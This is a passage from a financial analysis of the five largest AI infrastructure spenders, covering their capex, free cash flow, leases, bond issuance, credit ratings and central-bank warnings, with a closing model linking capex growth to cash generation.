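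When Microsoft rents from neoclouds, they bear much of the upfront cost, though they are less able to afford it. They buy the chips, often with borrowed money, and Microsoft pays them as it uses the capacity. CNBC reported that high debts and borrowing costs are putting pressure on the neoclouds. Bloomberg and CNBC reported in early November that Microsoft was reviewing these suppliers and had not decided which to drop. Microsoft did not confirm this. If it replaces some of them with its own data centres, more of the cost will appear in its capex.

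### Which year the $170 billion covers

In October, Microsoft cut its capex guidance for calendar year 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, though its fiscal year ends in June. Its capex was $118.1 billion from January to September, and Hood expects more than $50 billion from October to December, for a total of about $170 billion.

Microsoft's capex was about $145 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026. The company has not given a figure for the year to June 2027, but it spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter, plans to spend more than $50 billion in the second and expects spending to accelerate after that. These figures imply a total of more than $195 billion for the year. The $5 billion cut therefore moves spending into 2027 and does not point to a smaller build-out.

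### Dearer components and a larger stock of servers

Higher component prices added $25 billion to Microsoft's 2026 plan, or 13% of the total it announced in April. Microsoft expected about $5 billion of that in the second quarter. Spread evenly over the year, the increase is about $6 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the third quarter's new finance leases. Not all of the increase reduces free cash flow at once, because some of the equipment is leased.

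Microsoft can pass on part of the increase. Hood said in July that newer cloud contracts reflect the higher costs. But expensive memory also raises the price of PCs, and Microsoft earns a fee when a manufacturer installs Windows on one. Revenue from these fees fell 27% in the third quarter, partly because the PC market was weaker and partly because the end of support for Windows 10 had lifted sales a year earlier.

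The servers, networking equipment and software on Microsoft's balance sheet grew from $61 billion in mid-2022 to $191 billion by spring 2026, according to the Financial Times. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, so computing capacity has not necessarily grown in proportion.

A larger stock of equipment also costs more to replace. If the equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet assumes for its own servers, replacing $191 billion worth would cost about $32 billion a year at the original prices. Microsoft paid more than that for property and equipment in the third quarter alone. Most of its spending therefore goes toward expansion, which it could slow if demand weakened.

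### $329 billion of leases that have not begun

Microsoft has much less freedom to cut back on the data centres it has agreed to lease. Leases it had signed but that had not yet begun totalled $92.7 billion in June 2025. They grew to $196.6 billion by March 2026 and $329.1 billion by June, according to *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速* (钟, 2026).

These leases do not yet affect free cash flow or appear on the balance sheet. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that Microsoft starts paying only when the landlord hands over a finished building. The handovers will happen between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034. The $329.1 billion is the sum of all the future payments without discounting, so it overstates what the leases would cost in today's money.

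Microsoft has not disclosed how much will begin each year, btw.media points out. If the payments were spread evenly over 15 years, they would come to about $22 billion a year, or about 30% of Microsoft's free cash flow at its 2026 rate, before counting any revenue from the new data centres.

Signed customer contracts cover part of this cost. Microsoft's contracted backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier, though much of that growth came from OpenAI. The contracts last only 2.3 years on average, and Microsoft expects to turn about 30% of the backlog into revenue within 12 months. Many of the leases will not have started when these contracts end, so Microsoft will need renewals or new customers.

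Hood was asked in July how Microsoft would cope with overcapacity. She said most of its capex goes on processors, which it can order at fairly short notice. If demand changed, she said, Microsoft could slow those purchases and delay fitting out buildings. That is reassuring about chips, which made up most of the spending on short-lived equipment, itself roughly three-quarters of third-quarter capex. It is less reassuring about leases, because Microsoft would owe rent even on a half-empty building.

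### How investors reacted

Microsoft's shares rose nearly 6% in after-hours trading following the October results, then settled at a gain of about 3%, 格隆汇 reported. Alphabet's shares fell sharply the next day. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a widening financial divide among the largest AI spenders.

Revenue was also good news, at $1.7 billion above expectations. Analysts had forecast Azure growth of 44.8%. Investors seem to have disregarded a 12% fall in new commercial bookings, which Microsoft attributed to unusually large Azure contracts a year earlier.

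Investors were also untroubled by the leases. Microsoft's shares rose 9% after hours on the day in July when it disclosed more than $130 billion of new lease commitments, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026). Investors may have seen the leases as a sign of strong demand, or some may not yet have read the filing.

### Whether Microsoft is an exception

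Microsoft seems to be following Meta and Alphabet toward negative free cash flow, only later. It spent 68% of its operating cash flow on property and equipment in the third quarter, up from 43% a year earlier. Meta spent 65% in the third quarter of 2025, and its free cash flow turned negative a year later. Alphabet spent only 50% in that quarter, and its free cash flow turned negative three quarters later.

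The case for treating Microsoft differently is that its operating cash flow is growing by 29%, while Meta's grew by 9% over that year and Alphabet's fell. At that rate, Microsoft's would reach about $75 billion in the third quarter of 2027, and the company could increase its cash spending by 90% before free cash flow reached zero.

But its cash spending rose by 103% over the past year. If both growth rates continued, Microsoft would spend about $5 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter of 2027, a year earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines suggest. If spending grew by 70% instead, the rate Epoch AI found for the five companies together, Microsoft would still have about $8 billion left over.

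Microsoft repeated in October that it expects positive free cash flow for the fiscal year to June 2027. That is likely even if the first half of 2027 is weak, because free cash flow was $18.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose cash spending in the first half of 2027 doubles from a year earlier to about $133 billion, and operating cash flow grows by 29% to $132 billion. Free cash flow would be slightly negative for those six months but still positive for the fiscal year.

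Microsoft also pays shareholders about $10.2 billion a quarter through dividends and buybacks, which left $8.4 billion of the third quarter's free cash flow. It has $9.25 billion of debt falling due during the fiscal year. Hood said in October that Microsoft would "access additional sources of funding" when it considered the terms attractive. With so much income and relatively few bonds outstanding, it should be able to borrow more easily than most companies, but it is already preparing investors for the possibility that its own cash will not be enough.

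## Oracle: the company that ran out of free cash flow first

Oracle's operating cash flow stopped covering its capital spending in 2025, about a year before Amazon's did. In fiscal 2022, capital spending was 47% of operating cash flow, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. By fiscal 2026, which ended in May, it was 174%. Oracle generated $32.0 billion from operations that year and spent $55.7 billion on capital projects, so its free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion. Amazon's capital spending was a similar share of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, its worst quarter so far, but Oracle's stayed at that level over a full year.

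Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* quoted the firm's analyst Holger Mueller as saying in September 2025 that none of Oracle's competitors had had a negative quarter. He overlooked Amazon's seasonal outflow in early 2025, but Oracle's shortfall was not just seasonal. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to August 2025 was minus $5.9 billion.

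The table comes from Oracle's September results release (Oracle, 2026), which covers the three months to August. The next results are due on 14 December.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Of which customer prepayments | Capex | Free cash flow | Free cash flow without prepayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| September–November 2025 | 2.1 | 0 | 12.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
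| December 2025–February 2026 | 7.2 | 0 | 18.6 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| March–May 2026 | 14.6 | 4.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 | −6.5 |
| June–August 2026 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 28.5 | −5.4 | −16.8 |

Oracle's operating cash flow rose 184% from a year earlier in the latest quarter, to a record. Almost half of that cash flow was money customers had paid in advance for computing they had not yet received. Without those payments, operating cash flow would have risen 44%, and the free cash outflow would have been the largest of the five quarters. This comparison is a little unfair to Oracle, because some of the capex probably went on chips that the prepayments were meant to buy. But the apparent improvement since the winter came from customers paying earlier, while capex kept rising.

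### The OpenAI contract

The main reason for the spending is a contract to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

Oracle's contracted backlog stood at $455 billion at the end of August 2025, up 359% from a year earlier. Bondholders suing the company allege that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of this (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). Oracle has never published the figure. The backlog has since grown to $664 billion, so if OpenAI's part is still around $300 billion, it makes up about 45%.

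Oracle has to build data centers before it can bill customers for using them, so its capital spending comes much earlier than the revenue. In a presentation to analysts, Oracle (2025) projected cloud infrastructure revenue of $18 billion in fiscal 2026, $32 billion in 2027, $73 billion in 2028, $114 billion in 2029 and $144 billion in 2030. Its capital spending was $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and it plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. The total for the two years is about three times the cloud infrastructure revenue it had projected for them.

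The campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, is the furthest along of Oracle's large sites. Oracle said on its September results call that it had handed over six of the campus's eight buildings, with 75% of the planned capacity. The customer now takes only 24 hours to accept new machines. But Oracle has to pay for the equipment in the other two buildings before it can earn anything from them, and it has several more large sites at earlier stages.

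Finance chief Hilary Maxson told investors that once a project is fully running, nearly all its after-tax earnings before interest and depreciation become free cash flow, because Oracle has already bought the equipment. If she is right, the outflow comes from the speed of expansion and should end when Oracle slows down, provided customers pay as agreed for years afterwards.

Only 12% of the $638 billion backlog that Oracle had in May would become revenue within a year, according to Richmond (2026), in *Live: Will Oracle Smash Q1 Earnings Tonight?*. At Microsoft, the share is about 30%. In September Oracle expected to deliver about half of its backlog over the next three years, which leaves more than $330 billion for later.

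### If OpenAI pays late or takes less

The first risk is that Oracle opens its sites late. Analysts have asked about delays in New Mexico, where Oracle still needs an air permit for on-site power generation, and in Wisconsin, where it is working out the grid supply. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said neither site would affect revenue in fiscal 2027. He added that large sites open in stages over many quarters, so the effect of a delay is spread out. Even so, Oracle earns nothing on the money it has spent on an unfinished site, while interest on that money accumulates.

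A late payment by OpenAI would be more serious. At the contract's average rate, OpenAI would owe $15 billion a quarter, about 40% of the $37.1 billion in cash and securities Oracle held at the end of August.

If OpenAI took only half of what it has signed for, Oracle would lose $30 billion of revenue a year, about as much as the free cash flow it hopes to generate in fiscal 2029. Oracle would save some money on electricity and tax, but its debt and rent would stay the same.

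Oracle could try to rent the capacity to someone else. Magouyrk said customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips, and that customers had rented chips whose contracts ended in the quarter at prices 20% higher than before, though most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence that Oracle could re-let a modest amount of equipment in today's market, but much weaker evidence that it could rent out several gigawatts arriving at once, after the industry's best-known customer had cut back. OpenAI still makes losses and depends on investors for part of the money it owes.

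### Lenders, shareholders and customers

Oracle turned first to lenders. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026, according to its June release (Oracle, 2026). The total was about twice its free cash outflow, and much of the difference went into its cash balance, which grew from $10.8 billion to $31.3 billion.

For fiscal 2027 the company planned to raise about $40 billion more, half of it by selling ordinary shares gradually on the market. It completed that $20 billion sale between June and August. Murugaboopathy and Dogra describe a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion, but that amount overlaps with the totals for the two fiscal years, so adding them would count some money twice.

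Some of the borrowing is probably not on Oracle's balance sheet. The Financial Times reported in May that Oracle, like Meta, had used off-balance-sheet structures to build data centres. The bondholders say Oracle obtained $38 billion of loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin about seven weeks after it sold $18 billion of notes in September 2025. The loans and notes total $56 billion, which is $13 billion more than all the debt Oracle says it raised that fiscal year. If the bondholders' figure is right, at least $13 billion of the loans was either still undrawn or borrowed by separate companies.

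Customers have become the third source of money. By June they had prepaid for, or agreed to supply, $75 billion of hardware under Oracle's large AI contracts. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts over the summer, mostly on similar terms. Magouyrk described three arrangements, which affect free cash flow differently:

- A customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the chips. The prepayment raises operating cash flow and the purchase raises capex, so the two roughly cancel out, though often in different quarters.
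- A customer buys the chips and Oracle installs and runs them. The purchase never enters Oracle's capex.
- A supplier lets Oracle pay for equipment as its own customers pay. Oracle records short-term credit for equipment under financing, so it eases the strain on cash without improving free cash flow.

When Oracle provides the computing that customers have prepaid for, it will record revenue but receive no new cash. Until then, it owes those customers a service, much as it owes lenders money, although its reported debt does not include this obligation.

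Over the summer of 2026, prepayments and the share sale together brought in $31.3 billion, more than all of Oracle's capex. They also reduced its net debt from about $98 billion to $88 billion in three months. Meta, by comparison, had slightly more cash and securities than long-term debt at the end of September.

Oracle has kept paying a dividend, which cost $1.6 billion in the latest quarter. Its cash from operations does not cover its capex, so it is in effect funding the dividend with outside money too.

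### When free cash flow should return

In May the Financial Times reported that Oracle was not expected to have positive free cash flow again until fiscal 2030, which begins in June 2029. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?*, written after the September 2025 results, had forecast three years of outflows, with capex peaking at $88 billion by fiscal 2030. Oracle now plans to spend more than that in fiscal 2027.

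The company's forecast is more optimistic. Maxson declined to give a date in September, but at an investor day on 28 October she said free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, between December 2027 and May 2028. She expected it to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029 as capex declined, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026). That would make fiscal 2029 the first full year of positive free cash flow, one year earlier than forecast in May.

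Maxson also said Oracle would limit further fundraising to $20 billion through fiscal 2030. According to Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, half of that would be equity and half debt, and the limit excludes borrowing to replace old debt. Scott reports that Oracle said in November that a final capital raise had secured all the money it needed for its current investment programme.

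Oracle's funding gap looks manageable, at least for fiscal 2027. The company expects prepayments and supplier credit to limit its own cash spending on capex to $70 billion at most. If its operating cash flow, excluding prepayments, grows by 44% over the full year, as it did in the first quarter, it would reach about $40 billion, leaving a gap of $30 billion. The summer share sale covers two-thirds of that, and Oracle began the year with $32 billion in cash and securities.

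Fiscal 2028 is harder to judge. An analyst on the September call said Oracle had described it, along with fiscal 2027, as a peak year for capex, yet free cash flow is supposed to turn positive halfway through the year. For that to happen, either revenue has to rise very quickly, as the 2025 plan assumed, or customers have to supply much of the money again. If free cash flow turned positive because of new prepayments, that would be weaker evidence of recovery than if customers were paying for computing as they used it.

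Oracle (2026) told investors to expect revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, more than three times its fiscal 2026 total. If OpenAI is paying $60 billion a year by then, it will account for about a quarter of Oracle's revenue.

### How lenders and shareholders have reacted

Lenders have kept financing Oracle, though there are signs that they want higher returns. The bondholders say the notes from September 2025 soon traded at yields normally paid by companies with lower credit ratings, though they have an interest in saying so because they are seeking damages. An analyst also told Fortune (2026) in March that the hyperscalers' balance sheets were "very good with the exception of Oracle".

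Oracle's interest expense rose 55% from a year earlier to $1.4 billion in the latest quarter. That is nearly twice what Amazon paid in its second quarter, although Amazon's operating cash flow was about double Oracle's. Oracle's operating income grew just as fast as its interest expense, so interest still took up about 21% of it. Oracle can carry its present debt comfortably if that growth continues, but it has less room than the other four companies to absorb a halt in growth.

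Shareholders have been less patient. The shares were trading near $130 before Oracle announced its October targets (Prior, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*) and rose as much as 14% on the day of the announcement (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). But by 2 December the price was $107.18, down 44% since the start of the year and about 18% below its level before the announcement. Morningstar had valued the shares at $330 after the September 2025 results.

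Oracle would have had to sell about 64 million shares at the early September price of $157 to raise $10 billion, the equity half of the October limit. It would need to sell 93 million at the December price.

Also on 2 December, a New York judge refused to dismiss the bondholders' lawsuit. They allege that the documents for the $18 billion note sale concealed how much Oracle depended on OpenAI and how much more it already planned to borrow. The documents warned that Oracle "may incur additional indebtedness", which the bondholders call misleading because it already planned to do so. The law they are suing under requires them to show a significant misstatement or omission, but not that Oracle intended to mislead them.

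The ruling allows the case to proceed towards an exchange of documents, but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. Ehsan points out that the exchange could make details of the OpenAI contract public. Investors might then learn how much of the $664 billion backlog depends on OpenAI, and on what terms OpenAI can delay or reduce its payments.

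## How the shortfall is paid for across the companies

Oracle has drawn on nearly every source of money open to it, including lenders, shareholders, landlords and its own customers. The other four companies have each relied mainly on two or three sources. The bond figures in the table include bonds in foreign currencies and come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), an article by a bond manager at the investment firm Invesco.

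| $ billion | Cash in hand | Buybacks | Bonds sold in 2026 | New shares | Leases and outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.9 in June, plus securities | None in recent years | 99 | None | Few finance leases |
| Alphabet | 126.8 in March | Stopped in early 2026 | 80 | 62 sold, up to 28 more planned | 130.5 of leases not yet begun |
| Meta | 82.5 in September | Stopped in late 2025 | 25 | 37.5 arranged, up to 60 more planned | 33 from partners in two campuses |
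| Microsoft | Little need, as free cash flow is positive | Continuing | None | None | 329.1 of leases not yet begun |
| Oracle | 37.1 in August | Small | 25 | 25 since June 2025 | Leases worth almost three times a year's capex |

The columns can't be added together because bonds and shares bring in cash soon after they are sold, while a lease total is the sum of payments over 15 years or more. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put the five companies' lease-related commitments at about $820 billion in July, none of which appeared on their balance sheets as debt.

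### What each company turned to first

Amazon had no buybacks to stop, so it sold bonds in late 2025, when its spending was about to exceed its operating cash flow. Alphabet, which had very little debt, also borrowed first, then stopped its buybacks at the start of 2026 and began selling new shares in June.

In the last months of 2025, Meta stopped its buybacks, borrowed heavily and brought in partners for its Louisiana campus. It turned to issuing new shares a year later. Microsoft leased buildings and chips, which left landlords and smaller cloud companies to raise the money for them. Oracle had the smallest income and ran short of cash first, so it needed lenders before the others did. It then turned to shareholders and customers as its debts grew.

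None of the five began with a large share sale. Companies usually prefer to borrow, because interest costs less than the return shareholders expect and a share sale can suggest that managers think the shares are overpriced. According to FactSet, one reason Alphabet sold shares when it did is that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing stock market listings for 2026 and 2027, which would compete for the same investors' money. Selling shares also leaves a company more room to borrow later without losing its credit rating.

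### Buybacks have little left to give

The five companies' spending on share buybacks fell from a peak of $50 billion in the fourth quarter of 2021 to $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives, an investment commentary site. Microsoft probably accounts for most of the remaining buybacks, since Alphabet and Meta have stopped theirs.

Cutting buybacks leaves a company more cash to cover an outflow, though it doesn't raise free cash flow, which excludes buybacks. The $45 billion difference is well above the $26 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together burned in the third quarter.

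The companies have already cut buybacks, and ending the remaining ones would free only about $20 billion a year. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027, so they will have to cover most of the shortfall from savings or with money from outside investors.

### How much the companies have borrowed

The five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. Other counts differ, mainly because they include different kinds of debt. The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*, citing S&P Global, gives $70 billion for 2025 and $115 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

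EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies' bonds in 2026 as a whole. Brill's figures add up to $229 billion, at the bottom of that range. The true figure may be nearer $250 billion, because Amazon and Alphabet sold about $54 billion of bonds after June.

Brill says Microsoft sold no bonds. The headline of a blog post from early November, *Apple, Google, and Microsoft issue massive bond sales to fund AI expansion* (Mark, 2026), names Microsoft as a seller, but Brill wrote more than three weeks later and works in this market.

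Debt issuance equaled about a third of the five companies' capex in 2025. The proportion is about the same in 2026, with $250 billion of debt against the $777 billion of capex in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Operating cash flow has grown more slowly than capex, and the companies have covered the rest of the gap with share sales, smaller buybacks and, at Oracle, customers' prepayments.

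*AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that hyperscalers and data centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds worldwide by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier. That was under 6% of all corporate and government bond sales, but about a third of the increase in those sales from 2025.

Companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, according to figures Brill cites from SIFMA, a trade association. If issuance continued at that pace through November, the five companies' $158 billion of dollar bonds would be about 6% of the total. Those bonds would make up a somewhat larger share of investment-grade debt, the safer part of the market.

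### What lenders charge

The spread is the extra yield that investors demand over US government bonds. Brill writes that it was slightly less than 0.8 percentage points for investment-grade companies as a whole in late November, and he concludes that the heavy supply of bonds has not yet affected the broader market. Total yields are high by the standards of the past decade, which helps to attract buyers.

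An average for the whole market can hide trouble at particular companies, and there are signs that lenders have become choosier about AI debt:

- Oracle's spreads have widened, and the cost of insuring hyperscalers' bonds against default has risen.
- Investors placed orders for 2.5 times the bonds on offer in a $25 billion Amazon sale over the summer, down from 3.2 times in March, according to FactSet.
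- Lenders to data centre projects want faster repayment, more collateral and stronger leases, and prefer finished buildings to construction sites.

Brill is holding back some of Invesco's money because he expects AI bonds to get cheaper. That is useful evidence from a large buyer, though he would also benefit if other investors agreed and companies had to offer higher yields.

Four of the five companies could easily afford to pay more interest. If the group borrowed $300 billion in a year and spreads rose by one percentage point, the extra interest would be $3 billion a year, less than 1% of their operating cash flow. A bigger danger for them is that investors decide they already own enough AI debt and won't buy more at any reasonable price.

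### S&P's forecast of capex and net debt

*5.8万亿美元砸向AI* (金融界, 2026) summarises the new consensus forecasts for the five companies that S&P Global Market Intelligence published on 2 December 2026. The August capex figure also appears in an earlier edition, *The Price of Intelligence* (S&P Global, 2026).

| $ billion | August forecast | December report |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, 2026 to 2030 | 5,300 | 5,800 |
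| Net debt, fiscal 2027 | 231 | 311 |
| Net debt, fiscal 2028 | 141 | 285 |

Analysts now expect capex to exceed operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. After the October results, they raised their estimates for those three years by $189 billion for capex and $102 billion for operating cash flow, which adds $87 billion to the expected shortfall.

The most telling change is for fiscal 2028, when analysts now expect net debt to fall by $26 billion. In August they expected it to fall by $90 billion, as the companies began to generate spare cash again. Even the smaller drop is hard to reconcile with negative free cash flow, which normally makes net debt rise. Analysts may be counting on more share sales, since both Alphabet and Meta have plans for them.

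The forecast debt of $311 billion equals about five months of the five companies' combined operating cash flow. That cash flow was roughly $720 billion over the latest four quarters, if Meta's third-quarter rate is used for its full year. If it grows by 23% a year, the trend reported in Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex vs cash flow*, the debt would equal closer to four months of operating cash flow.

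This comparison shows how quickly the companies could repay the debt if they stopped building, but while they continue, capex leaves no operating cash flow for repayment.

The group figure also understates Oracle's debt burden. The company's net debt of $88 billion at the end of August equaled almost two years of operating cash flow, or nearly three years excluding customers' prepayments.

In August, S&P Global argued that the build-out had not taken on the financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. It said the key risk was a shift from cash to debt before the returns were proven. By December, it reported that operating cash flow no longer paid for the whole expansion and that the gap was adding to net debt.

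### Credit ratings

S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating in July from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing its capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Many pension funds and insurers limit how much debt they hold below investment grade, so another cut would leave Oracle with fewer possible lenders. Moody's rating in July was one notch higher than S&P's, with a negative outlook.

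The other four are a long way from a downgrade. FactSet found that their total debt was no more than about one times EBITDA, which is yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. After subtracting cash, their debt was well below the 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA at which rating agencies typically consider a downgrade.

Brill makes a similar case for the hyperscalers as a group. Their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion, so the ratio of debt to EBITDA has stayed near one. But EBITDA leaves out the cost of equipment, which is what is draining their cash, so a company can keep this ratio steady and still need to borrow more every year.

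In August, S&P Global Ratings said in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that it expected negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at the six largest hyperscalers, which include SpaceX as well as the five. It does not project a recovery until 2029, according to ChannelWise. Microsoft generated $54 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months, so the forecast looks too gloomy for Microsoft in 2026, unless S&P uses a much stricter definition or means the fiscal year to June 2027.

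S&P also has to rate these companies without knowing what their AI spending earns, because they don't disclose it to the agency. Nangle (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* that S&P's analysts assume the investments will work out, then set limits on how much debt each company can carry at its present rating. The high ratings are good evidence that the companies can bear their debts if the investments work out, but much weaker evidence that they can if the investments fail.

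### Debt outside the companies' accounts

Leases and joint ventures make the companies' own debt ratios look better, because someone else borrows. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that these arrangements change the risk without removing it. A separate company that owns one data centre can borrow a far larger share of its value than Meta or Microsoft would borrow against their whole business. For instance, BlackRock's $12 billion debt sale for Meta's Texas campus equals 86% of the campus's expected $14 billion cost.

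Such a company depends on one tenant's rent and on what the building would be worth to someone else. A fall in demand for AI computing would hurt both at many data centres at once. Mark Habib, who covers digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, said in October that the largest hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

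### Whether strong balance sheets are enough

Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, told the Financial Times in May that borrowing was less risky for the companies because they started with strong balance sheets and their cash outflows would be brief. Phillips wrote in October, after Meta's results, that the health of the AI boom depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets".

Post's argument has held up well on the balance sheets, but the shortfall he called "short" is now expected to last about three years rather than a few quarters. When he made the argument, analysts expected cash generation to improve in 2027. They now expect outflows until fiscal 2028, and Brill doesn't expect the hyperscalers to return to positive free cash flow until 2029.

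One test of Phillips's claim is what the companies would have to do if they couldn't borrow or sell shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle held about $327 billion in cash and securities at the dates in the table. That would cover more than a year of outflows at the rate Brill expects for 2027, though the companies couldn't safely spend all of it.

The companies could also spend less. The table shows how much each company would have had to cut its latest quarter's cash capex to bring free cash flow up to zero.

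| | Cut needed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | None |
| Meta | 6% |
| Alphabet | 18% |
| Oracle | 19%, or 59% without customer prepayments |
| Amazon | 44% |

Without Oracle, the other four companies could have avoided needing outside money by cutting their combined spending by 13%. Outside money therefore funded only a modest part of the companies' spending in the third quarter. Growth in that spending depends much more on outside money, because nearly all the increase planned for 2027 is beyond what the companies' operations bring in today.

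Both positions are partly right. If the bond market closed, four of the companies could survive by building less, as Post's argument implies, but the boom would be much smaller than the one investors have paid for. Purchase commitments and leases would also make the cuts slower and more painful than the percentages suggest. Oracle has the least choice because it has promised to build capacity for OpenAI and has fewer resources of its own.

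Investors have so far remained willing. Meta found enough demand to enlarge its share sale in October, days after its shares had fallen 7%.

### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

Officials have become more worried during 2026. In March and April, the 20 market professionals who answered the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* survey most often named geopolitical risks and an oil shock, but they also mentioned debt-financed AI spending. AI was at the top of the list in the Fed's November report on financial stability.

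The Fed estimated in its November report that seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have not begun, and more than $2 trillion is guarantees and contracts. The Fed warned that losses in a downturn could be larger than the companies' balance sheets suggest.

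Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *How to Read an AI Headline* that the $3 trillion is a maximum, with no discount for payments due many years from now. Most of it is the companies' own leases and orders, much of which will become capex that analysts already include in their forecasts.

Cape Fear puts guarantees for other companies at about 4% of the total, or $120 billion. They may now be higher, because Alphabet's guarantees come to $98.5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia's largest guarantee could reach $105 billion.

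The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and others involved in financing AI computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of that exposure is to companies with excellent credit, so the total is not a forecast of losses. Insurers, pension funds and private lenders could lose money too.

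The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion, close to the sum of the Fed's $3 trillion and the $800 billion of debt on the seven companies' balance sheets. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank had already expected outside investors to finance about half of all AI infrastructure spending over five years. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank found in July 2026 that some weaknesses in credit markets had grown but that the UK financial system had remained resilient.

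The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output would lose about 1.2% over two years if AI raised productivity less than investors hoped, technology companies cut their capex sharply, and asset prices fell, according to 高 (2026), in *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*. East Asia would be especially exposed because it makes so much of the AI hardware. AMRO, the region's economic monitoring body, calculates that if growth in AI investment fell back to its 2024 level, economic growth in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia could slow to 2.5% in 2027, from an expected 4.1% in 2026.

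## Whether and when the spending returns as cash

Lenders and shareholders are covering the shortfall because they expect the new data centres to bring in far more cash than they cost. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set out the argument in a letter to shareholders. AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. Chips, servers and networking equipment then earn money for five or six years, and buildings for more than 30.

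When AWS grows quickly, free cash flow falls even if every purchase is a good one, because each year's purchases are much larger than the earlier ones now producing income. If it grew slowly, income from its older data centres could pay for the new ones. Jassy expects the returns to be "quite attractive" a couple of years after the equipment enters service. He compares the build-out to AWS's early years. According to the Financial Times, AWS weighed on Amazon's balance sheet for years before it produced more than half of the company's profits.

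### A model of growth and cash

A hypothetical investment costs $100 and brings in $30 of cash a year for six years, starting a year after the purchase. It brings in $180 in total, a return of about 20% a year.

Now suppose a company makes this investment every year and spends 70% more each time. In a year when it spends $100, it spent $58.80, $34.60, $20.40, $12.00, $7.00 and $4.10 in the six years before, starting with the most recent. Those earlier investments total about $137 and bring in 30 cents per dollar, or $41, so free cash flow is minus $59.

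For any growth rate *g*, the formula is:

**Cash in ÷ capex = 0.30 × [1 − (1 + g)⁻⁶] ÷ g**

| Yearly growth in capex | Cash in for each $100 of capex |
|---|---|
| None | $180 |
| 20% | $100 |
| 40% | $65 |
| 70% | $41 |
| 100% | $30 |

If an investment returns 20% a year, free cash flow is zero when capex also grows by 20% a year. The two rates match because working back from this year's capex to earlier, smaller purchases uses the same arithmetic as discounting future income. A company will burn cash for as long as its capex grows faster than its rate of return.

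Cash capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 108% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. With spending growing that fast, even excellent investments would use more cash than they generate, so the negative free cash flow is consistent with Jassy's argument.

It is also consistent with bad investments. Suppose the same $100 brought in $30 a year for only three years. The company would get back $90, a loss of $10 on every $100 spent. Yet if capex grew 70% a year, the cash coming in would still cover 34% of it, compared with 41% for the good investment. Investors would struggle to spot that difference in the accounts of a company that also sells advertising or groceries.

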